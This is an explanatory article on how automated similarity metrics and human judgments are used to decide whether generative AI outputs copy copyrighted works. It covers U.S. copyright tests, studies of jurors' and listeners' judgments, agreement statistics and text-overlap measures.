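# Deciding When an AI Output Copies: Automated Similarity Metrics and Human Judgment

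## What it means for an output to copy

Generative AI systems learn from huge collections of text and images, much of it under copyright, and some of their outputs resemble a particular existing work. Developers screening outputs before users see them, researchers measuring how often a model copies, and courts then have to decide whether such an output copies the work. People can judge individual cases, but they can't review millions of outputs. Engineers therefore also use automated similarity metrics, which are programs that compare an output with a reference work (the existing work it may have copied) and return a score. The simplest metrics count the runs of words that two texts share. Others use a neural network to estimate how similar two images or texts are.

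A similarity score and a reader's judgment can differ widely. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) shows a row of pictures of Super Mario, the plumber from Nintendo's video games, ranging from a literal copy to the bare idea of a video-game plumber. A Google image model generated all but the first, and as far as the researchers know, the generated pictures appear nowhere in the training data. If a picture keeps the character but changes the pose and drawing style, a program that searches for near-identical images would give it a low score against any particular picture of Mario, but a reader would recognize him at once. American law is closer to the reader's judgment here, since an image that people still recognize as Mario can infringe, even though anyone may draw a video-game plumber.

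### Four questions in one

"Did it copy?" can mean any of four things:

- Resemblance: how alike are the output and the reference work?
- Derivation: did the output come from the work, or would the model have produced the same thing without training on it?
- Storage: do the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain the work?
- Infringement: does the output break copyright law?

An output copies a work only if it derives from that work, but comparing the two shows only how closely they resemble each other. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a leading case on originality, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined two poets, each ignorant of the other, who write identical poems. Any similarity metric would give the pair the highest possible score, although neither poet copied. Lawyers call this independent creation, and it is a hard defense to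 make for a language model whose training data included the poem. The model might still have produced a short or conventional line without that poem, but testing this would require training a second model without it, which is expensive.

Memorization means that a model's weights encode specific training data. Researchers cannot read this data directly from the weights, so they infer memorization from extraction, which means prompting the model to output the data. If a model has memorized a chapter but never outputs it for any user, there is no output to judge for copying.

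### What makes a copy unlawful

In the United States, an output infringes copyright only if four things are true. The reference work must contain original expression that copyright protects. Whoever made the output must have had access to the work, since otherwise the likeness is a coincidence (courts have sometimes accepted a very striking likeness in place of proof of access). The output must take enough of the protected expression to be substantially similar to it. Finally, there must be no valid defense. The best-known defense is fair use, for which courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and how the use affects the work's market.

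A person can copy a work and still produce something that a jury finds not substantially similar to it, as a dispute over a tattoo shows. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced Jeffrey Sedlik's 1989 photograph of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis, made a stencil and inked the portrait on a friend's arm. She also posted pictures of the session in which the photograph was visible. Sedlik sued. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), the first appeals-court decision in the case, she conceded that four of those posts were substantially similar to the photograph because they reproduced it, and the jury found that they were fair use. The jury also cleared the tattoo, but because it found the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph.

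Because only protected expression counts, a court must set aside ideas, facts, methods, stock scenes and very short phrases before comparing works, a step called filtration. In *Feist*, a publisher had taken listings from another company's telephone directory. The Supreme Court treated the names and numbers as facts that anyone may copy and found no originality in the alphabetical arrangement, so there was nothing to infringe. A metric that counted matching characters in the listings would have shown heavy copying, which would have been accurate as a measure of resemblance. In a separate opinion in the tattoo case, Judge Kim Wardlaw cites another appeals court, which wrote that jurors struggle to see that there is no infringement when 90 percent of one work copies the other but the copier left alone the protectable part, perhaps 15 percent.

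Filtration can also remove too much. In a 1970 case about greeting cards, the Ninth Circuit agreed that many of the elements shared by two companies' cards, including common phrases, were not protected on their own. It still found infringement because the first company's combination of text, artwork and layout was original and the second company's cards reproduced it. A comparison that discards each unprotected element separately would miss that combination.

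The more of a work that remains after filtration, the further its protection reaches. Haviv and colleagues describe a spectrum from thin to thick protection. A standard product photograph gets thin protection. Another photographer may shoot the same bottle, and only literal copying, which reproduces the image exactly or almost exactly, infringes. A novel gets thick protection, which extends to non-literal copying, so someone who rewrites every sentence may still infringe by keeping the distinctive characters, their relationships and the structure of the plot. One cut-off score cannot serve both cases, because only a score near the maximum should raise concern for the photograph, while a retelling of the novel could infringe with hardly a phrase in common. Protection can also change over time, for example when an original device becomes a genre convention, so even a well-chosen cut-off may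 become outdated.

### Who decides whether the likeness is substantial

After filtration, someone still has to decide how much similarity is too much. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 about the line between an idea and its expression: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." American courts have often left the decision to ordinary people.

A classic version of the ordinary-observer test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which a songwriter accused Cole Porter of stealing his tunes. Judge Jerome Frank allowed experts to help decide whether Porter had copied anything but, as GW Law's *Complaining Works* explains, he held that only lay listeners should judge substantial similarity. He reasoned partly that a popular songwriter earns money by pleasing the public, so the wrong lies in taking what pleases them. Judge Clark, dissenting, thought Frank had it backward,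 since experts could help a court see which parts of a song copyright covers.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so much of the entertainment industry, requires a plaintiff to pass two tests. Under the extrinsic test, a judge or jury, with expert help where needed, breaks the works into elements, filters out the unprotected ones, and compares the rest. Under the intrinsic test, jurors compare the works as a whole, without experts, and decide whether an ordinary reasonable person would find their "total concept and feel" substantially similar. When the court introduced the tests in 1977, in a suit over McDonald's advertising characters, the extrinsic test covered ideas and the intrinsic test covered expression. Later decisions moved more of the expression into the extrinsic test, until in 1990 the court described the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid of analysis."

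The extrinsic test produces a list of similarities and differences, and neither test produces a number. For the tattoo, Judge Anthony Johnstone listed Davis's finger pose, his expression and hair, the light and shadow on his face, and the angle of view as shared features. Von Drachenberg pointed to the extra shading, altered hair and missing black background as differences. No rule sets how much each feature counts or how many matches are enough. Differences do not cancel similarities either. Johnstone repeats an old maxim that plagiarists cannot excuse themselves by showing how much of their work they did not take. Some metrics, however, let differences offset similarities. If a score divides the shared material by the length of the output, a copier can lower it by adding new text.

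The intrinsic test produces only a yes or no. The tattoo shop had advertised the portrait as "100% exactly the same as the reference," but the jury disagreed, and jurors do not have to give reasons. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict because it does not second-guess juries on this test. Johnstone notes that the court has never reversed a finding of no infringement under the test. He and Wardlaw agreed to uphold the verdict only because precedent bound them. Both wrote that they would otherwise have found that the tattoo infringed, and Wardlaw suggested dropping the intrinsic test and relying on filtration.

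That decision is no longer law, because a June 2026 order by Chief Judge Murguia in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) vacated it and sent the case to a larger panel of the same court. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyers urged that panel to abandon the intrinsic test. The panel heard argument on September 29 and had not ruled as of November 1, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026). The two-part test rests on older cases and remains in force for now.

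### Memorization and infringement

Much technical research doesn't address these legal steps. Researchers show that a model can reproduce its training data, and others then take the result as evidence of infringement. Haviv and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

Memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for an output to copy protected expression. Models also memorize material that copyright does not protect. Extraction studies have recovered phone numbers, book titles and characters' names, and one recovered the generic mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts. Filtration would probably remove all of these. A search for memorized passages or pictures would also miss some copying. Image models can draw recognizable copyrighted characters from prompts that do not name them,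 without reproducing any one training image, and language models can retell a protected story in new words with its characters and relationships intact.

The strength of the necessity argument depends on what "memorization" means. If it means storing a specific picture or passage, the Mario images risk infringement without it. But the model presumably draws Mario so well because it trained on many pictures of him, and one could reasonably call that memorizing the character. Under this wider definition, the argument is instead that the usual tests overlook copied characters and plots because they look for particular passages and images, which is still a serious problem for anyone choosing a metric.

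Haviv and colleagues' claim about storage is more contested. In a 2025 law review article, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann count a work as memorized when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it under copyright law, and a German court has taken the same view. Haviv and colleagues reply that extraction is nothing like opening a PDF, because attackers supply some of the knowledge themselves. For example, the researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model prompted it with passages from the book. The group compares such a model to an encrypted file that contains all the information in a book but whose key nobody holds, and argues that such a file is arguably not a copy of the book.

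The reply works best against attacks that use long prompts to extract short passages. It is weaker where attackers recover passages hundreds or thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), because a prompt cannot account for text it does not contain. This dispute is about the model, so even if Cooper and Grimmelmann are right, someone who wants to know whether a given output infringes still has to compare that output with protected expression. For that comparison, the group would have evaluators check whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original.

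### Counting a metric's mistakes

Suppose people have agreed on whether each of 100 outputs copies, and a researcher wants to know how well a metric matches their decisions. The metric gives each output a score, and an output counts as a copy if its score is above a chosen threshold. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Metric flags it | Metric passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it a copy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
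| People say it is not a copy | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of true copies among all items checked, here 10 percent. The metric produces eight false positives, which are outputs it flags although people see no copying, and two false negatives, which are copies it does not flag.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are copies, here 8 of 16, or 0.5. Recall is the share of copies that the metric flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.8. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.62, and it falls toward zero if either precision or recall does. F1 ignores the 82 outputs that the metric correctly left unflagged. That is usually an advantage when copies are rare, because accuracy, which counts those outputs, is then misleading. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 90 of the 100 outputs, the same accuracy as this metric.

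If a higher threshold makes the metric flag only six outputs, five of them copies, precision rises to 0.83 and recall drops to 0.5, but F1 hardly changes, at 0.63. F1 therefore would not help a user of the metric choose between the thresholds. A developer who wants to block copies before users see them might prefer the lower one, while someone about to accuse a writer of plagiarism should want the higher one.

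The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the metric is run at the original threshold on 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are again copies. If it still catches eight of them and wrongly flags the same share of the rest, it raises 88 false alarms, and precision falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision measured on a test set full of copies is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where copies may be much rarer.

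When people grade similarity on a scale instead of answering yes or no, researchers often report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. (If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the correlation in the table is 0.58.) A metric that always returned half the human grade would correlate perfectly with it, so researchers can't determine where to put the threshold from a high correlation alone.

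All these figures depend on the human labels being correct. If a second group of people decided that two of the eight copies the metric caught were not copies, precision would fall to 0.38 and recall to 0.75, even though the metric had not changed. People disagreed in this way about the Miles Davis tattoo. A jury put it in one row of the table, but two appeals judges would have put it in the other.

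## Collecting human judgments to compare a metric with

To test a metric, a researcher needs pairs of works that people have already judged. Court verdicts are one source, since courts have the last word on infringement. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test*, reports that American judges still expect copyright owners to allege substantial similarity when they sue over a model's outputs. But a study of music lawsuits shows that verdicts are awkward to use as labels.

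### Verdicts, listeners and algorithms in 40 music cases

In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) studied 40 disputes from seven jurisdictions, resolved between 1915 and 2018. Thirty of the disputes were American, and 18 of the 40 ended in a finding or admission of infringement. Fifty-one people compared the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average. Twenty-eight of them heard the original recordings. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a synthesized piano in the same key and at the same tempo, and separately read only the lyrics. All participants read adapted jury instructions, rated each pair's similarity on a five-point scale, and answered yes or no to whether the second song infringed.

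The yes-or-no answers were barely informative. On average, people who heard the recordings agreed with the outcome in 57.9 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent for melodies and 51.5 percent for lyrics. Someone who always answered "no" would have agreed with the outcome in 55 percent of cases, and the listeners leaned toward "no."

The similarity ratings did much better, matching 83 percent of outcomes when the researchers averaged the ratings of everyone who heard the recordings and chose the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of case. Averaging cancels out some of the listeners' quirks, and the cut-off corrects for their reluctance to say yes. This is a good reason to collect ratings on a scale even if the metric's final output is yes or no. A "no" could mean that a listener heard little similarity, or that they heard a lot but thought the law allows it.

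The researchers also tried two algorithms. One lines up the notes of two melodies, counts the matches and divides by the melodies' average length. With its best cut-off, about 45 percent, it agreed with 30 of the 40 outcomes, or 75 percent. The other, Musly, compares the overall sound of recordings and agreed with 27. The listeners beat the melody algorithm by about three cases, which is too few to establish that people are better. All three figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same 40 cases they scored it on.

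The two algorithms differ much more in how well they predict listeners' ratings than in how well they predict court verdicts. The melody algorithm's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings of the bare melodies and 0.41 with their ratings of the full recordings. Musly's correlation with the ratings of the recordings was only 0.07. On verdicts, the algorithms were three cases apart, so a researcher who checked only verdicts would have missed the larger difference.

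A verdict also depends on more than similarity. In two of the cases, *Selle v. Gibb* and *Repp v. Webber*, the melodies were remarkably alike, but the defendants won because they had almost certainly never heard the other song. In another, an advertisement for a Pfizer drug used nearly the same drum pattern as an earlier track, and the judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was so common. George Harrison lost the case over "My Sweet Lord." More than half its notes match those of "He's So Fine," but people who heard the recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5. If a researcher used these outcomes as similarity labels, a metric could score worse for measuring similarity correctly.

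Lawsuits that reach a verdict are also disproportionately hard to judge, because parties tend to settle or drop the clearest disputes. In a preliminary study of 17 cases, Yuan and colleagues included randomly paired songs that had never been in dispute. Participants judged nearly all of these pairs correctly, compared with 50 to 60 percent of the disputed pairs. A metric that performs poorly on litigated songs might therefore do well on ordinary outputs, most of which are presumably easier.

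The study shows how far short excerpts alone can predict an outcome, but its participants, unlike jurors, decided by themselves, online, without testimony or argument. All but three were native Chinese speakers, while most of the songs were in English, which may partly explain why they learned so little from the lyrics. Also, judges rather than juries decided some of the cases.

### Choosing the judges and the question

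Whether to recruit lay people or experts depends on what the metric is supposed to replace. The ordinary-observer test calls for lay people, while filtration calls for someone who knows which elements are stock. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator of copied fiction, notes that even experts disagree about when a character is distinctive enough to protect. In the music study, musicians matched the outcomes about as often as everyone else, but the study included only 11 musicians.

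Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, wanted judgments about harmony and timbre, so they recruited mostly experienced musicians. Their 83 participants heard a reference clip and two others, and chose which one matched the reference better in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, with "neither" as a third option. Comparing clips this way means participants don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means. But the better match may still be far from a copy, so these answers can test whether a metric ranks pairs correctly but can't set its threshold for copying.

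The team asked about a "match" and avoided words like "plagiarism" and "copy", which have legal overtones. They mixed in 30 cases with obvious answers and dropped participants who did badly on them. They asked about one attribute at a time because earlier researchers had found that listeners often disagree about overall musical similarity.

Researchers who want labels for protected expression also have to decide how to exclude unprotected elements from the comparison. The easiest way is to tell people to ignore them. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Jamie Lund played people melodies from two real cases and found that changing features such as tempo and instrumentation changed their judgments of infringement, even when the melodies stayed the same. The alternative is to remove the elements before anyone compares the works, as the melody-only recordings did. Yuan and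 colleagues expected those recordings to bring listeners' judgments closer to the courts' decisions, but they did not. Removal can also destroy an original combination of ordinary parts, as in the greeting-card case. It seems safest to collect separate ratings of the whole works and the filtered works, and to record which set a metric is meant to predict.

The instructions have no standard wording. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) reports that, as of its publication, no federal appeals court offered model jury instructions on substantial similarity, and the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its own. *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?* (Lee and Moshirnia) predicts that lay people will find substantial similarity more often when someone points out the alleged similarities. If so, researchers shouldn't show raters the passages that a metric has matched, because this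 would bias the ratings toward the metric's results.

Training raters and screening them against written guidelines should produce more consistent labels, but the labels then reflect the guidelines, so they are weak evidence of what an untrained reader would think. *GENIE* (2026), which measures how novel a story is, selected four freelancers whose answers in a trial of 100 judgments fitted its written guidelines. Each then made 1,500 judgments in about five hours, or about one every 12 seconds.

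### Telling people that one work is a copy

Jurors have usually heard how the plaintiff made the work and whether the defendant copied it before they consider substantial similarity. The law expects them to set this information aside and compare the two works. Balganesh and colleagues tested whether people can do this.

In their first experiment, 152 people recruited online rated eight pairs of images from 1 to 7 and were told to base their answers entirely on the works. One group read that the second artist had copied the first, and the other read that the second artist hadn't known about the first work. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.009). The effect was clear for two pairs of rugs, but ratings of an *American Gothic* pair barely differed between the groups. Without the two rug pairs, the evidence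 for an effect was only marginal (p = 0.068).

The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a ten-point scale. All 493 participants read jury-style instructions and learned that the second photograph was a copy. Some read that the original photographer had spent two months setting up the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. This labor is irrelevant under copyright law, but the average similarity rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group. In the two-month group, 28.7 percent of people gave a 9 or 10, compared with 20.1 percent in the ten-minute group. Telling people that the copy had cut the original's sales by more than 60 percent made no detectable difference, but that comparison had only 141 participants and could have missed a small effect.

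The researchers offer two explanations. People who know a work is a copy may search harder for similarities, or they may disapprove of copying and want the copier to be liable. The labor result fits the second explanation better, because everyone in that experiment knew about the copying.

It's hard to say how large these effects would be in a courtroom. The participants rated similarity but didn't decide whether it was substantial. Balganesh and colleagues acknowledge that jurors take more time and hear so much evidence that a single fact might not stand out. They also argue that a trial could have a stronger effect than their brief, neutral sentences, since jurors may see a sympathetic artist and a copier who acted out of self-interest. The experiments at least show that an instruction to look only at the works doesn't fully succeed.

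### Telling people that an AI made it

A second irrelevant fact, whether a person or an AI made the image, matters more for this subject. *AI Artists on the Stand* (Avery and Schuster, *UC Irvine Law Review*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the maker. Its 397 American participants read about a company that wanted advertisements in the style of Jessica Cassatt, an invented painter. A freelance designer made the images in one version, and an AI art generator made them in the other. Both versions said that the maker's knowledge of art included Cassatt's paintings and that Cassatt had sued.

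Participants saw the same images whichever version they read. To make sure the result didn't depend on a particular picture, the researchers swapped the original and the alleged copy for half of the participants, and gave some people a different pair. The instructions explained that copyright does not protect style and that two works are not substantially similar if they share only style. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The first survey took place in July 2023. In October the researchers repeated it with 204 new participants, using one set of images and replacing the large company with a small business.

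| Average agreement (0–6) | Designer, July | AI, July | Designer, October | AI, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| I would sue if I owned the copyright | 2.50 | 3.36 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
| I would find infringement as a juror | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 2.77 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In July the AI label moved the average answer on infringement from below the midpoint of the scale to above it. But a statistical model that included the label along with participants' age, gender, race and familiarity with art and AI accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in their answers. The AI group in July also favored harsher remedies. It awarded higher damages on average ($7,719 against $5,931), but that gap could be due to chance.

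The July survey also asked how much the new image resembled the original, without mentioning the law. The averages were 4.10 for the AI and 3.81 for the designer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.29 points, compared with 0.72 for "substantially similar," which suggests that a plain question about appearance may be less vulnerable to this bias, though the label could still affect perceived resemblance.

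Avery and Schuster suspect that participants wanted to punish a use of AI they thought was unfair, and participants did rate the AI's image as taking less effort and being less ethical to create. They may also have assumed that a machine was more likely than a designer to have copied Cassatt's paintings. Some of the effect would then come from a guess about copying, much like the effect of being told about copying in the first *Judging Similarity* experiment. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Avery and Schuster say they did not design it to determine the mechanism.

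Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, found a similar bias in their own simulated lawsuit. Participants were more likely to find infringement, and less likely to find fair use, when the researchers described the defendant's work as AI-generated. The bias is therefore unlikely to depend on the Cassatt story. These results don't show how often the label would change a real verdict, since real jurors hear both sides and deliberate together. Avery and Schuster, whose data are from 2023, also expect attitudes to shift as people get used to AI.

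The simplest precaution when collecting labels is to hide who or what made each work. Describing AI's involvement in softer terms may not be enough. In experiments on a related bias, people enjoyed writing less when they believed AI was involved, and Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, reports that no reframing the researchers tried reliably reduced this. Hiding the maker is right for a metric of resemblance, but less clearly right for one meant to forecast verdicts, because real jurors will usually know that the defendant used AI. Ratings from participants who also know this might predict verdicts better, but only because the metric's target would include the jurors' bias.

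### Measuring agreement

Once the labels are in, a researcher can check how far people agree. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Second rater: copy | Second rater: not a copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: copy | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First rater: not a copy | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 pairs, but they would agree on some pairs even if neither looked at the works. Each rater says "copy" 30 percent of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "copy" for 9 percent of pairs (0.3 × 0.3) and "not a copy" for 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 58 percent.

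Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters used. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark that compares similarity scores from neural networks with human judgments, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.60 or above counts as substantial agreement. Batlle-Roca and colleagues cite this convention for a version of kappa that handles more than two raters.

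Kappa depends heavily on how common copies are. Suppose the raters again disagree on 20 pairs, with each rater calling 10 of them copies, but agree on only 2 copies and 78 non-copies. Raw agreement is still 80 percent, but chance agreement rises to about 79 percent and kappa drops to 0.05. A low kappa on a collection with few copies may therefore be a poor measure of how careful the raters were, and kappas from collections with different proportions of copies aren't directly comparable.

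For ratings on a scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports alpha for people comparing pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale. It was 0.606 for similarity of form, 0.329 for similarity of meaning, and 0.373 for overall similarity. The low agreement on meaning matters for copying because non-literal copying may leave little similarity of form for raters to agree on. Two raters' scores for meaning were still within one point of each other 81.5 percent of the time. Alpha can be low despite such close scores if most ratings fall in a narrow range, because even random ratings in that range would often be close.

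The same researchers showed raters some pairs a second time, after a long delay and with the responses in reverse order. Raters repeated their exact score for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, the most of any of the three questions, even though they agreed with one another least on meaning. With so few repeats this is only suggestive, but individual raters seem to have had fairly steady standards that differed from person to person. If so, a clearer definition of "similar" might improve agreement, but asking raters to be more careful wouldn't help much.

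High agreement between raters does not make their judgments correct. Two raters who both know that an AI made an image could share a bias and still have a kappa of 1. Kappa can reveal inconsistent judgments, but finding a shared bias takes an experiment like Avery and Schuster's, in which some people see a label saying that an AI made the work and others don't.

### What a metric can achieve when people disagree

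In the example with a kappa of 0.52, a researcher could treat the first rater as a metric and the second as the truth. Precision and recall would both be 20 of 30, for an F1 of 0.67. A program that scored 0.67 against the second rater would do as well as the first rater, although 0.67 looks mediocre by itself, so researchers should report human agreement on the same pairs next to a metric's score.

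A metric can, however, agree with a human rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with the same probability, p. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree on 80 pairs out of 100, p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, and p is about 0.89. A perfect metric would then agree with either rater on about 89 pairs. The other 11 would be counted as the metric's mistakes, although the rater made them. The majority of three such raters would be right about 96 percent of the time, so a researcher could use their majority vote as a more accurate set of labels for testing the metric.

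Something like this may have happened in *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. An automated judge matched people's preferences in 72.4 percent of comparisons, while people matched one another in 59.1 percent. The 59.1 percent comes from just 154 comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Adding raters reduces only random errors. If people disagree because they have different standards, as the repeated ratings of meaning suggest, there may be no single right answer to recover. The Miles Davis tattoo is probably such a case. A metric could at most predict how opinion would divide, for example that 60 percent of people would call the tattoo a copy. *Aligned Machine* supports reporting the spread of ratings alongside kappa, which would preserve the disagreement that a majority vote would discard.

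Metrics should do better on clear cases. In *ReFigBench*, the judge was right about half the time when its scores for two figures differed by less than two points, and 87 percent of the time when they differed by more than ten. A developer could run a similar check on a copying metric to find the scores at which it agrees with people no better than chance, and have people review the outputs with those scores.

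## Measuring shared wording in text

The simplest text metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference work and take no account of what the words mean. They run quickly, and anyone can check a result by looking at the matching passage. One invented sentence is enough to show how they differ:

"the old keeper lit the lamp and waited for the last boat"

Suppose this sentence is the reference work, and an output repeats it with "watched" in place of "waited."

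### The measures

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. In a 12-word sentence, a five-word run can start at any of the first eight words.

n-gram overlap = runs in the output that also appear in the reference work ÷ all runs in the output

Five of the eight runs include the changed word, so three survive and the overlap is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.38. The overlap depends heavily on where the changes fall. If the output replaces the fifth and tenth words instead, no five-word run survives, even though 10 of the 12 words remain in the same order.

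The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of text that both texts contain. Here it is seven words, "the old keeper lit the lamp and." This measure ignores every match except the longest, so an output that copies one sentence can score the same as one that copies fifty.

The longest common subsequence is the largest number of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is 11. (Researchers abbreviate both this and the longest common substring as LCS, so it pays to check which one a paper means.) ROUGE-L, which began as a way to grade automatic summaries, turns the subsequence into a score between 0 and 1:

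precision = longest common subsequence ÷ words in the output

recall = longest common subsequence ÷ words in the reference work

ROUGE-L = the F1 of this precision and recall

Precision and recall are both 11 ÷ 12, so ROUGE-L is 0.92. ROUGE-L is less sensitive to scattered changes than to reordering. An output that moved the second half of the sentence to the front would keep every word but score only 0.5. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between matching words, so common words far apart in a text can add to it.

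Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. For the changed sentence it is one if the program counts words and three if it counts characters. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, divide the distance by the length of the longer text, which gives a similarity score:

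similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Measured in words, the similarity is 1 − 1/12, or 0.92. Edit distance counts any additional text as a difference, so if the output contained the whole sentence unchanged among 108 other words, the similarity would be 0.1. The measure therefore suits texts of similar length, such as a passage and a model's attempt to continue it.

MinHash is for searching large collections. A program first reduces each text to its set of short runs, known as shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number in either:

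J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Computing this for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. The shingle with the smallest number overall is equally likely to be any shingle in either set. The two texts' smallest numbers match only if that shingle is in both sets, so the chance of a match is J. The program repeats this with k hash functions and estimates J as the share of matches. The typical error is √(J(1 − J) ÷ k), or about 0.05 when J is 0.5 and k is 100. The estimate ignores where the shingles occur and how often. A copied page also barely changes the score of a long book. MinHash works best for finding candidates for closer comparison.

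None of these measures works well on a paraphrase such as "after kindling the lantern the aged watchman stayed up until the final ferry came." A reader would recognize the same scene, but the two sentences have no five consecutive words in common. The ROUGE-L of 0.23 comes entirely from the word "the," which appears three times in each.

Stock wording creates the opposite problem. Suppose one software notice reads "this program is free software and you may copy share and change it under the terms of the license below," and another is identical except that it has "library" in place of "program." There are few ways to grant this permission, so copyright protects little of the wording.

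| | One word changed | Paraphrase | License notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word overlap | 0.38 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Longest shared run | 7 words | 1 word | 18 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Edit similarity, in words | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Every measure rates the license notices as the closest pair.

### Units, run length and normalization

A program can measure shared wording in words, tokens or characters. Tokens are convenient for a developer working with one model, but models split text differently, so a passage that is 50 tokens long in one model may be longer or shorter in another. Characters avoid that problem. The changed sentence shares a run of 34 characters with the original. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), a study of models that imitate authors, would count this as a match because it sets a minimum of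 25 characters. The run is too short for the 50-character rule that, according to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI used to look for test questions in GPT-4's training data. Meta's rule for Llama 3 was eight tokens.

Run length has a large effect even on one sentence. The changed sentence keeps 7 of 10 three-word runs but none of 5 eight-word runs. Short runs catch copying with scattered edits, but they also catch common phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find a single length that works. They deleted every exact copy of certain 50-token passages from a model's training data and retrained the model. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of those passages word for word, partly because near-copies with shorter matching runs had stayed in the data.

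Normalization means removing differences that shouldn't count before comparing texts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copying by language models, converts text to lowercase for its word-based measures. For ROUGE it also reduces words to their stems, so that "waits" and "waited" match. It scores only the first 100 words, so copying after that point doesn't affect the result. Without generous normalization, small differences can prevent a match under a strict rule. One baseline in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* returns 1 only if the entire source passage appears in the output, so changing a single word lowers the score to 0.

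### What to search and how to add up the matches

An output is much more likely to share wording with something on the web than with one particular novel. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared outputs with 10 terabytes of public web text because the companies behind the models they tested do not disclose their training data. The collection ended in March 2022 and left out private sources, so it missed some reproduced text. The researchers also discounted wording that the model could have copied from the user's prompt.

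A comparison can detect copying only if the source is in the collection and the search finds it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 research papers. When they gave GPT-4o a disguised version and its source, it recognized the plagiarism 89 percent of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, it succeeded 68.5 percent of the time.

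Once a program has found the matches, it can report the longest one or the share of the text that they cover. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, define the second option as follows:

coverage = tokens inside a shared run of at least L tokens ÷ all tokens in the text

With L set to five words, the changed sentence has a coverage of 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, although its five-word overlap is 0.38. The choice of text for the denominator matters more. Suppose a 600-word answer includes 300 consecutive words from a 90,000-word novel. The match covers half the answer but only about 0.3 percent of the novel. If those 300 words were a complete poem, the match would cover the entire work. A single percentage can't distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to report the length of the longest match, the share of the answer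 that matches, and the share of the source that matches.

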